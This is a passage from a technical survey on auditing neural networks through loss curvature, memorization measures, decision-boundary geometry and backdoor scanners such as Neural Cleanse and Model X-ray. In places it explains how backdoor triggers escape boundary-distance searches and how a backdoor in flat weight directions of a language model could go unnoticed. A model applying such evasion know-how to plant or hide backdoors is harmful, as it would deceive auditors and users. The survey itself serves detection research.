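where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, v is a random list of +1s and −1s, and h is 0.001. They average over ten choices of v and over every pass through the training data, and they drop a constant factor because only the ranking of the images matters.

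Garg and colleagues compared the results with Feldman and Zhang's published scores and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity can be high for two lists of positive numbers even when they are uncorrelated, because it doesn't subtract their averages. For example, the lists 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of zero.

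Their test on mislabeled images is more convincing. They gave between 1% and 10% of the training images a random wrong label, trained a ResNet18, and ranked the images by curvature. The table shows the AUROC for picking out the mislabeled images by curvature and by two alternatives: the network's lack of confidence in the given label, and Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors.

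| Dataset | Mislabeled | Curvature | Lack of confidence | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| MNIST | 10% | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.974 | 0.842 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.909 | 0.850 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.843 | 0.834 | 0.846 |

Curvature is clearly the best of the three measures when few labels are wrong. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, it barely beats lack of confidence, which is much simpler to compute. Ranking images by curvature also revealed labeling errors that were already in the datasets. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did.

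Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason. Under assumptions about the stability and accuracy of training, they proved that

|mem(i)| ≤ (average curvature around i) / L + c

where mem(i) is the memorization score of example i and L is the largest possible loss. The constant c is the same for every example, so the theorem suggests a linear relationship. As a numerical bound it is useless on ordinary datasets. One part of c is about 4mγ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ is the allowed gap between training loss and true loss. With m = 50,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, this part alone is about 2,000, and a memorization score can't exceed 1 anyway.

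Ravikumar and colleagues then checked the relationship on 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks. They sorted the training images into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the extremes. This is good evidence of a trend but weak evidence about single images, because the plot doesn't show the spread within each bin. The theorem also uses the sum of the eigenvalues, while the experiments estimate the sum of their squares. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 2 have the same sum as 4 and 0, but the squares add up to 8 for the first pair and 16 for the second.

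### Measuring a finished model

An auditor who has only the final weights can't average curvature over training, which matters because curvature changes as the network trains. Garg and colleagues found that curvature around CIFAR-100 training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around 20 passes through the data, and then fell. By then the network classified most training images correctly and was mainly becoming more confident, which flattens the loss around them. Curvature around held-out images kept rising. High curvature around an image in a finished classifier can therefore mean either that the network memorized the image or that it wasn't trained on it.

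Someone with records of the training run has simpler options. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a proxy for memorization that averages an example's loss over all passes through the data. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) cites a strong rank correlation between memorization scores and measures of how quickly and reliably a model learns an example. Both proxies rely on the tendency of networks to fit memorized examples late.

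Curvature is also less informative about single examples in *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on small sets of faces and ImageNet photographs until they began to reproduce their training images. With the faces, average curvature around held-out images diverged from average curvature around training images at about the point where copying began to rise sharply. On ImageNet, the loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so it did not signal the copying. But once a model was copying heavily, the curvature around a particular image did not predict how often the model copied it.

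### Splitting a model's weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, approached the problem from the weights. They tried to find the parts of a language model that recite memorized text, without telling the method which text the model had memorized. They used *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a cheap approximation to the curvature of the loss with respect to one table of weights. It has four steps:

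1. Run the model on a sample of text, here about 20 million tokens. At each token, record the list of numbers a that enters the table and the gradient g of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products of all pairs of entries in a to get a matrix A, and do the same with g to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pairing of an eigenvector of G with one of A defines a component of the weight table, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it.
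4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps it and removes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. They tested it on web passages whose next 48 tokens the model could reproduce exactly, and on famous quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off, and with *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which removes the smallest components of a weight table without using any data. Perplexity measures how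 badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Web passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on similar web passages but on no quotations, and the model still had most of the quotations memorized afterward. The curvature edit generalized to them much better. But SVD did about as well on this model without using curvature, which the theory does not easily explain. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1B version of the model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained, compared with 39.6% after SVD.

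The curvature edit also did better than the SVD edit in a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. After the curvature edit, the network gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit and 10.5% before either edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

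The edited language model also got worse at mathematics and at recalling facts. It kept 66% to 74% of its original scores on mathematics and 74% to 86% on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, compared with 93% to 99% on questions where the prompt contained the answer and 95% to 106% on tests of logical reasoning. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for common facts, such as a country's largest city.

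Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or whether precise calculation just relies on directions that little else uses. They also don't claim to have erased the memorized text. When they varied the position of the prompts, the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Garg and colleagues associate memorization with high curvature of the loss as the input varies, while Merullo and colleagues associate it with low curvature as the weights vary. Both associations can hold even if only the weights vary, because Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples. Suppose a model has memorized the first of its 1,000 training passages. One direction in weight space affects a skill that every passage uses, such as grammar, and another affects only the memorized passage.

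| Curvature of the loss | Grammar direction | Memorization direction |
|---|---|---|
| On the memorized passage | 2 | 100 |
| On each of the other 999 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 |

The loss on the memorized passage curves fifty times as sharply along the memorization direction as along the grammar direction, but the average loss over all passages curves only one-twentieth as sharply. Moving the weights by 0.5 along the memorization direction raises the loss on the memorized passage by 12.5, which destroys the memory, but raises the average loss by only 0.0125. Moving them equally far along the grammar direction raises the loss on every passage by 0.25. Goodfire's explanation of its own work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes a flat direction as one that matters to very few examples.

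The method may have the most trouble finding text that appears very often in the training data, which models are especially likely to memorize. By the same arithmetic, if 50 of the 1,000 passages were copies of the memorized one, the average curvature along its direction would be 5. That direction would then rank above the one for grammar, so the edit would leave it in place.

In *On the Geometry of Memorization*, Bathula reports a related pattern in how a network's internal representations bend as the input changes. The representations bent a great deal whether the network was trained on meaningful or random labels, but the bending was smooth and widespread with meaningful labels and came in rare, sharp spikes with random ones. An average over inputs would hide this difference.

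### A later test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it fit all the images, including the noise. When they kept only about the top 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, they could not separate accuracy on real images from accuracy on noise images this way, however many directions they kept.

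They then gave wrong labels to 10% of the ordinary images. The method worked across the whole network when they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labeled images. When they included the mislabeled ones, the separation largely disappeared, except in certain layers. The mislabeled images also contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion, which the simple averaging argument does not predict. An auditor would therefore need to know which data are correctly labeled before using the method to find mislabeled data.

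Memorized examples can also share directions. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. In small transformers trained on regression problems, removing flat directions from an MLP layer improved performance on new problems, closing about half the gap to the best performance reached during training. Removing them from an attention layer only made performance worse.

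*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) change a language model only along directions that K-FAC identifies as flat, so that the model can learn or forget something without losing its other abilities. Their success supports the idea that the model's handling of ordinary text depends little on these directions, which is also why a backdoor that uses them could go unnoticed.

### Flagging memorized text in a language model

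The averaging problem also affects the LLC, since its usual estimate depends on the average loss over a dataset. *Interpreting Complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this by recording the loss on each example separately during the random walk. An example's *per-sample LLC* is the average rise in its loss, scaled as in the usual estimate. Memorized examples should score high because fitting them depends on precise settings of the weights.

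On MNIST with 10% of the labels wrong, the mislabeled digits had clearly higher values. The post then describes a GPT-Neo language model fine-tuned on simple children's stories and a few "trojans". Each trojan pairs an ordinary opening with a strange continuation, such as a long string of zeros and ones. The four trojans in the post's table scored between 270 and 364, while the seven ordinary stories scored between 170 and 217.

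This result is promising, but the sample is very small. The trojans look nothing like children's stories, and the post acknowledges that simpler methods could also catch them. Without a comparison to equally strange texts that the model had not seen in training, we can't tell whether the score detects memorization or strangeness. The model's starting losses on the trojans ranged from 4.9 to 10.1. If these are average losses per token, the highest is close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give, so it's unclear how well the model had memorized that text.

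### How much a model can memorize

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the total amount a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they trained hundreds of transformers, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data that included purely random sequences. Learning one random sequence doesn't help a model predict another, so any improvement on a particular sequence must be memorization. If a token carries 11 bits of information and it takes only 1 bit to specify it using the trained model, the model has stored 10 bits. The total stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

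Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with small transformers and random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

Measured memorization also depends on the counting rule. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, and found that they memorize up to 2 bits per adapter parameter. The paper counts a random sequence as memorized only if the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits. In one run, training reduced the encoded length from 1,068 bits to about 840, still above the threshold, so the measured memorization was zero.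 The paper therefore treats its figures as lower bounds.

Like expressive capacity, these numbers describe what an architecture can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits. If each memorized passage took 100 bits beyond what the model could predict anyway, the model would have room for about 250 million passages. An auditor can't determine from this figure which passages the model holds or whether any of them is dangerous.

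### Memorized examples that nobody has listed

Input curvature and the per-sample LLC both require an example that the auditor already has. For instance, they could help a hospital check whether a model had memorized particular patient records. With a language model, the hospital could also enter the start of each record and see whether the model completes it. Goodfire notes that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its first chapter heading, but someone had to think of trying that heading to discover this.

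The curvature edit comes closer to handling unknown examples, because it suppressed quotations that weren't used to design it. But it produces an edited model rather than a list of what the original had memorized. An auditor could run both models on many prompts and study where their outputs differ. Many of the differences would involve arithmetic and rare facts, which the edit also damages, and a memorized passage would appear only if one of the prompts triggered it. Merullo and colleagues also needed some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

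A guarantee that covers every example, known or unknown, has to come from the training method. Under *differential privacy*, any single example can change the probability of ending up with a particular model by a factor of at most e^ε. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that no example can then have a memorization score above 1 − e^(−ε). This bound is 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1, but 0.99 for ε = 5, which is almost no limit. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, even the 500 most memorized images scored well below the bound. To use the guarantee, an auditor has to verify how the developer trained the model.

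## The distance and curvature of decision boundaries

Most of the measures so far depend on a network's scores or its loss, and both can change while its answers stay the same. The decision boundary, where the winning class changes, moves only if some answers change, so studying it avoids the problems of rescaled weights and overconfidence. However, its shape depends heavily on the training method, and a network with a distant, flat boundary keeps the same answers when its input changes slightly, but those answers may still be wrong.

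### Distance, curvature and fragmentation

We can draw a classifier with two inputs as a map, coloring each point by the class the network predicts. The borders between colors are the decision boundaries.

*Boundary distance*, or *margin*, is the shortest distance from an input to a decision boundary. Suppose class A's score exceeds class B's by 3x + 4y − 10. The boundary is the straight line where this difference is zero. At the point (4, 2) the difference is 10, and it falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance moved straight toward the line, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 units away.

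*Principal curvature* measures how sharply a boundary bends. It is 0 for a straight line and 1/r for a circle of radius r. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface, which can bend differently in two perpendicular directions. A mountain pass rises toward the peaks and falls toward the valleys, so its two principal curvatures have opposite signs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

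*Fragmentation* is the number of separate patches of color. A map of three countries, each in one piece, has a fragmentation of 3, and adding four enclaves would raise it to 7.

The distance from data points to the border, the border's curvature and the number of patches can vary independently. For example, a straight border can pass very close to every data point and still have no curvature and create only two patches.

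### The plane through three images

Nobody can draw a map in 3,072 dimensions, so Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew slices of it. Each slice is the plane through three images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each point on it is

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

The point a = b = 0 is the first image, and a = b = 1/3 is an equal blend of all three. The network was evaluated at 2,500 points on each plane. Some backdoor scanners now use the same kind of plane.

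A plane through images of random pixels would show much less. Somepalli and colleagues found that such planes consist mostly of large, uniform areas, and one of their networks classified all the random images they plotted as birds. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output for almost all images of random pixels.

They then trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and calculated the share of points that two of the resulting networks classified the same way. ResNet18 networks trained with SGD agreed on 83.7% of points, and vision transformers on 75.1%. Sharpness-aware minimization raised the agreement to 87.2% and 75.2%, but lowered the transformer's test accuracy from 75.5% to 74.7%. Convolutional networks of different designs produced similar maps, while transformers and fully connected networks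 differed from them and from each other. An auditor with one model can't measure this agreement, but should expect that some details of any map would change if the model were retrained.

Fragmentation can be measured on a single network. Somepalli and colleagues measured it in ResNet18 networks of different widths, trained with 20% wrong labels. Test error peaked at a width of 10, close to the interpolation threshold of double descent. Fragmentation, averaged over 1,000 planes, also peaked sharply near that width. Agreement between training runs dropped there, so many of the extra patches differed between runs. Very narrow and very wide networks both had few patches, although the narrow ones had failed to fit the training data, so low fragmentation is as ambiguous as low absolute deviation.

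The researchers concluded that the peak in test error comes mainly from unnecessary patches of the wrong class away from mislabeled images, rather than from the patches around those images. They measured the average distance to the boundary in ten random directions from each of 5,000 images. As the width increased beyond 10, this distance grew even around mislabeled images, yet test error fell. In their plots, mislabeled images lay just inside their patches at a width of 10 but near the center at a width of 64. In a wide network, an example can therefore be far from the boundary even if the network memorized a wrong label for it.

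### Boundary distance and generalization

When a decision boundary is far from the training images, new images that differ slightly from them should fall on the same side of it. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reported a very strong correlation between boundary distances and the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its measure combined distances at several layers and corrected them for scale.

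Distances in the input space are less informative. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton and Theunissen, 2023) found that these distances generally don't predict generalization unless the search for the boundary is limited to suitable directions. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes these directions as the principal components around a training example, along which the data vary most.

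A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose all real data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), and the boundary is the line x + 10y = 0. The nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is about 0.1 away, almost straight down, where no real data occur. Along the axis, the boundary is one unit away. The shorter distance indicates how easily an attacker can fool the classifier, and the distance along the axis indicates how well it will handle new data. The 2024 work also notes that training methods designed to enlarge margins haven't improved generalization.

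### Fifty directions to the boundary

A flat slice can't show how many different directions lead quickly to a boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, investigated this with a repeated search:

1. Find the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it, keeping every pixel within its valid range.
2. Find the smallest such change that is perpendicular to the first.
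3. Continue, making each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

The search may miss a closer boundary, so the distances are upper limits. Paiton and colleagues applied it to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. They compared a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with one given *adversarial training*, which includes images altered to cause mistakes. The table shows how many of the 100 images change class within a given distance, inferred from the networks' accuracy figures. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

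| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In the ordinary network, changes of this length altered the answer for 89 images even in the tenth direction.

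If the boundary is close to the image in many perpendicular directions, it must bend around the image, or boundaries with other classes must lie nearby. A single flat boundary couldn't produce this result, just as someone west of a straight north–south border will never reach it by walking north.

Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found, and the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they included more directions. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. But the distances cover only the mixtures that reached a boundary within the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the mixtures may have done so in some cases.

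They then measured the boundary's curvature, using networks with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. The paper's main text mentions 50 boundary points, while its appendix describes ten directions for each of 50 images. Every point they measured had both positive and negative curvatures, like a mountain pass. The boundary bent more sharply in the directions their search had found than in random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter, most clearly in the directions from the search.

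Curvatures from different papers may not be comparable. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature should be 0.1, but Paiton and colleagues found that one published formula had an average error of 150,000. They also criticize a second formula, whose average error was 0.01. One extra zero among ten values would cause exactly this error, so the second formula seems correct apart from that zero.

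### The effect of the training method

Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a larger network, a WideResNet-70. With ordinary training, its boundary distances were nearly the same as the ResNet-50's. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's distances were somewhat larger, but the difference between the two networks was much smaller than the difference between the two training methods. Curvature followed the same pattern, although they measured it around only ten images for the larger network. They concluded that the training method affects boundary distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does.

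Judging generalization from the distance and curvature of the decision boundary is risky. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a closer and more sharply curved boundary than the adversarially trained one, but it classified 95.3% of test images correctly, compared with 90.8%. An auditor who took a distant, flat boundary as a sign of accuracy would rank these two networks in the wrong order. The auditor could more safely conclude that the adversarially trained network resists small changes to its input, probably because of how its developer trained it.

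The finding is based on two training methods and two related convolutional architectures. Somepalli and colleagues found clear differences between architectures, but they included transformers and looked at where the boundaries lie rather than how close or curved they are.

Boundary distance may also be of little use for detecting a backdoor. A trigger that turns a black square of 3 by 3 pixels white changes 27 values by 1 each, which moves the image a distance of √27, or about 5.2. This is more than 20 times the distance at which the ordinary network had already changed its classification of nearly all the images, so a search for the nearest boundaries would find many others before the one the trigger crosses.

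### Counting the pieces of a boundary

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its complexity can also be measured by counting them. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) rewrites the network's output as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of a set of linear functions. The boundary is where F equals G, and the paper's algorithm lists every piece of it.

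The number of linear pieces in a decision boundary can differ greatly from the number of linear regions. The function |x| + |y| − 1 has four linear regions, and its boundary is a diamond with four sides. Changing the −1 to +1 keeps the same four regions, but the function is then positive everywhere and has no boundary.

Piwek and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 30 units, to separate two classes arranged in a spiral. The table shows averages over ten runs.

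| Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% |
| With random noise added | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% |

Among the trained networks, those with fewer boundary pieces were more accurate and more resistant to noise. The number of linear regions ranks the three training methods in the same order, so this experiment doesn't show that counting boundary pieces adds information beyond the region count. During training, though, the boundary count usually peaked later than the region count.

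Adversarial training simplified the boundary on both the spiral and CIFAR-10, but it raised accuracy on the spiral and lowered it on CIFAR-10. A simple boundary is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy across tasks. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats long and short pieces of the boundary alike. Their method is also impractical for large models, especially those with many inputs or layers.

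### Boundaries in models that write text

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary, so we can treat every token as a class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two most likely next tokens have equal scores. The final layer computes these scores as linear functions of a vector of numbers, the model's *features*. The distance from the features to the boundary between two tokens is therefore the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the scores differ by 3 and that length is 1.5, the distance is 2.

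In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the decision boundary in two language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They adjusted for the size of the features, then averaged the distance over likely alternative tokens and over all the tokens of an answer. Wrong answers tended to lie closer to the boundary. On three sets of reasoning questions, the distance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. The distance is useful for flagging individual answers that may be wrong, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt would have to change to produce a different answer. A backdoored model could also give its triggered answer with high confidence, far from any boundary.

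Another option is to treat each complete output as a class. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu et al., 2025) defines the boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most likely outputs are equally probable. One 8-billion-parameter model has about 10^169,790 possible outputs, far too many to compare, so the paper samples a few thousand outputs per prompt and calculates the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the top two. This value is zero on the boundary. If the top two outputs have probabilities of 40% and 10%, it is (ln 4)², or about 1.9.

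The estimates can be rough. With 10,000 samples, they were within 64 of an estimate from 20,000 samples in about 90% of cases. But an error of 64 at the boundary would make two equally likely outputs appear to differ in probability by a factor of about 3,000. The meaning of a low value is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues found lower values on harmful prompts after safety training and interpret them as favoring refusal, but a low value could equally reflect a near tie between two harmful answers.

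*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) provides the closest counterpart to the three-image plane. It blends the internal activations that different prompts produce after a model's first layer and tracks how the output changes. The output typically stays almost constant, changes abruptly at one boundary, and then settles again, while hundreds or thousands of individual units switch sign over the course of the blend. These boundaries become sharper with training and model size and appear to separate prompts with different meanings. The blended activations may not correspond to any real text. None of these three studies of language models measured the boundary's principal curvatures.

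## Scanning image classifiers for backdoors by their decision regions

An ordinary image classifier has decision boundaries so close to every photograph that searching for the nearest one is unlikely to expose a backdoor. Researchers design backdoor scanners to detect rarer signs, such as one small change that moves every image into the same class, or a class that takes up far too much of the input space. These scanners can catch most backdoors of the kinds their designers have studied. But normal scores vary with the dataset and the architecture, so an auditor usually needs scores from many comparable models to interpret one.

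### One change for every image

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker needs a trigger that works on any image it is added to and is small enough to escape notice. A backdoored network should therefore contain a shortcut, a single small change that moves images of every other class into the target class. The change in an adversarial example, by contrast, is tailored to one image and usually does nothing to others.

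Wang and colleagues measure the size of a change by the number of pixels it covers, which suits triggers better than distance does. A 3-by-3-pixel white square can move a CIFAR-10 image much farther than the distance to its nearest decision boundary, but it covers only 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

Their method searches for the smallest trigger for each class in turn. A candidate trigger has a pattern Δ, which gives the new colors, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced). Adding it to an image x produces

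x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a possible target class t, the search adjusts m and Δ on a set of clean images to minimize

(average loss when the correct answer for every x′ is t) + λ · (sum of all the values in m)

The first term is small when the network puts the altered images in class t, and the second is small when the trigger covers few pixels. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the trigger still sends nearly all the images to class t.

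The method then checks whether any class's trigger size is abnormally small. It measures the spread of the sizes by their *median absolute deviation*, which is their median distance from the median size, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation of a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median by more than twice this spread.

For example, one backdoored network sorted photographs of German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset into 43 classes. The median trigger size was 64.47 pixels and the spread was 13.24. The trigger for class 33 covered 16.12 pixels, which is below the median by 3.65 times the spread, so the method flagged that class.

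The cutoff of 2 is less strict than it seems. If trigger sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would fall below the cutoff by chance, or roughly one class in every clean network with 43 classes. The rule works only if the sizes in clean networks have fewer extreme values than a bell curve.

Wang's original paper, *Neural Cleanse*, reports that the method flagged all six of the backdoored networks tested, which had up to 2,622 classes, and that the true target class always had the smallest trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images of every class, and that most classes have no backdoor, since otherwise a small trigger would not stand out.

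### Smoother around the trigger

*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that a backdoored network's function is less intricate around inputs that carry the trigger, which lie in a broad region of the target class. The paper tested the expectation that such inputs would lie in a thin sliver of the target class, surrounded by the class they came from, since a stop sign with a sticky note on it still looks mostly like a stop sign.

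They added random noise to an input 250 times, recorded which class the network chose each time, and calculated the entropy

W = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of noisy copies that went to class k. If all 250 copies go to one class, W is 0. If 200 go to one class and 50 to another, it is 0.50. A high value means that the input is close to a decision boundary compared with the size of the noise.

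On FashionMNIST, Grosse and colleagues found that noise often changed the predicted class of ordinary test images but rarely changed that of images with the trigger. When they added a pattern that the network had not learned as a trigger, noise affected the images as it did ordinary ones. Networks that had learned their trigger better tended to have lower entropy around triggered images. Kendall's τ between the entropy and the trigger's success rate was about −0.5 on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the researchers stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% accuracy.

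They then built a detector that compares how much the entropy varies across a batch of clean images with how much it varies across a batch with some pattern added. They used three clean networks and nine backdoored ones for each dataset. The AUROC for telling working triggers from other patterns was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on FashionMNIST.

These scores apply only when the tester already has the trigger. An auditor would first have to find candidates, for instance with Neural Cleanse. When Grosse and colleagues generated candidates for every class of their clean and backdoored networks, the detector flagged all of them, including those from clean networks. Each candidate also made its network assign 100% of a separate set of images to the candidate's class. A clean network therefore has patterns that behave like triggers, and its function is smooth around those too. An auditor can use smoothness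 to confirm that a pattern overrides the rest of the image, but not to determine whether someone planted it.

The detector was also inconsistent on *universal perturbations*, patterns that make a network misclassify many images, though not necessarily as the same class. Its AUROC for telling images with these patterns from clean images was 0.56 on FashionMNIST, which is close to chance, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, where it ranked the two kinds almost exactly backward.

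### Whether a backdoor adds complexity

A function can be smooth around triggered images and still be more complex overall. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied how much complexity a model needs to learn a backdoor. They trained classifiers to minimize

(loss on clean examples) + β · (loss on backdoor examples) + λ · (size of the weights)

and raised β from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images falls as β rises. A steep fall near β = 0 means that the model picks up the backdoor easily.

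Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor. A strong penalty on weight size stopped them from learning it, and over a range of settings they still classified clean images accurately. Support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which are more flexible, could learn the backdoor without any increase in weight size if their settings already allowed a complex function. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a model has to become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already highly complex.

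Neural networks were vulnerable to backdoors at every setting tested. The tests used ResNets fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes, with backdoor examples making up 5% of the training data. For a ResNet-18 trained for 10 passes through the data, the trigger worked on 42% of test images, and accuracy on clean images was 95.9%. For a ResNet-50 trained for 50 passes, the figures were 81% and 98.8%. The larger network with longer training was better at both tasks, so limiting complexity enough to block a backdoor may also reduce accuracy.

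A small example shows how the two studies' results fit together. Suppose a linear classifier chooses class A when its score is positive. Ordinary images score between −3 and 3, and the weight vector has Euclidean length 2, so every ordinary image is within 3/2 = 1.5 units of the boundary. A backdoored version also gives a weight of 10 to one pixel, which is 0 in ordinary images and 1 in triggered ones.

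| | Clean version | Backdoored version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights | 2 | √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2 |
| Scores of ordinary images | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| Greatest distance of an ordinary image from the boundary | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Scores of triggered images | no trigger | 7 to 13 |
| Distance of a triggered image from the boundary | no trigger | 0.7 to 1.3 |

A backdoored classifier has larger weights than a clean one, as Cinà and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Ordinary images are also closer to its decision boundary than they would be in a clean classifier. Triggered images are farther from the boundary than ordinary ones, so noise changes their class less often, as Grosse and colleagues found.

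An auditor can't easily use the growth in weights, because detecting it requires comparing the model with the same model before the backdoor. Changing the training algorithm can alter the size of a network's weights far more than a backdoor does, and a large network's weights may not need to grow at all. The closeness of ordinary images to the decision boundary is a more promising sign, since an auditor can look for it in a single model.

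### Maps of the decision regions

In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for this crowding on planes through three clean images, like those Somepalli and colleagues used to compare networks. They extend each plane well beyond the three images and record the network's predicted class at 100 × 100 points. In backdoored networks, the regions around the three images were usually smaller than in clean ones, and the attacker's target class often filled most of the surrounding area.

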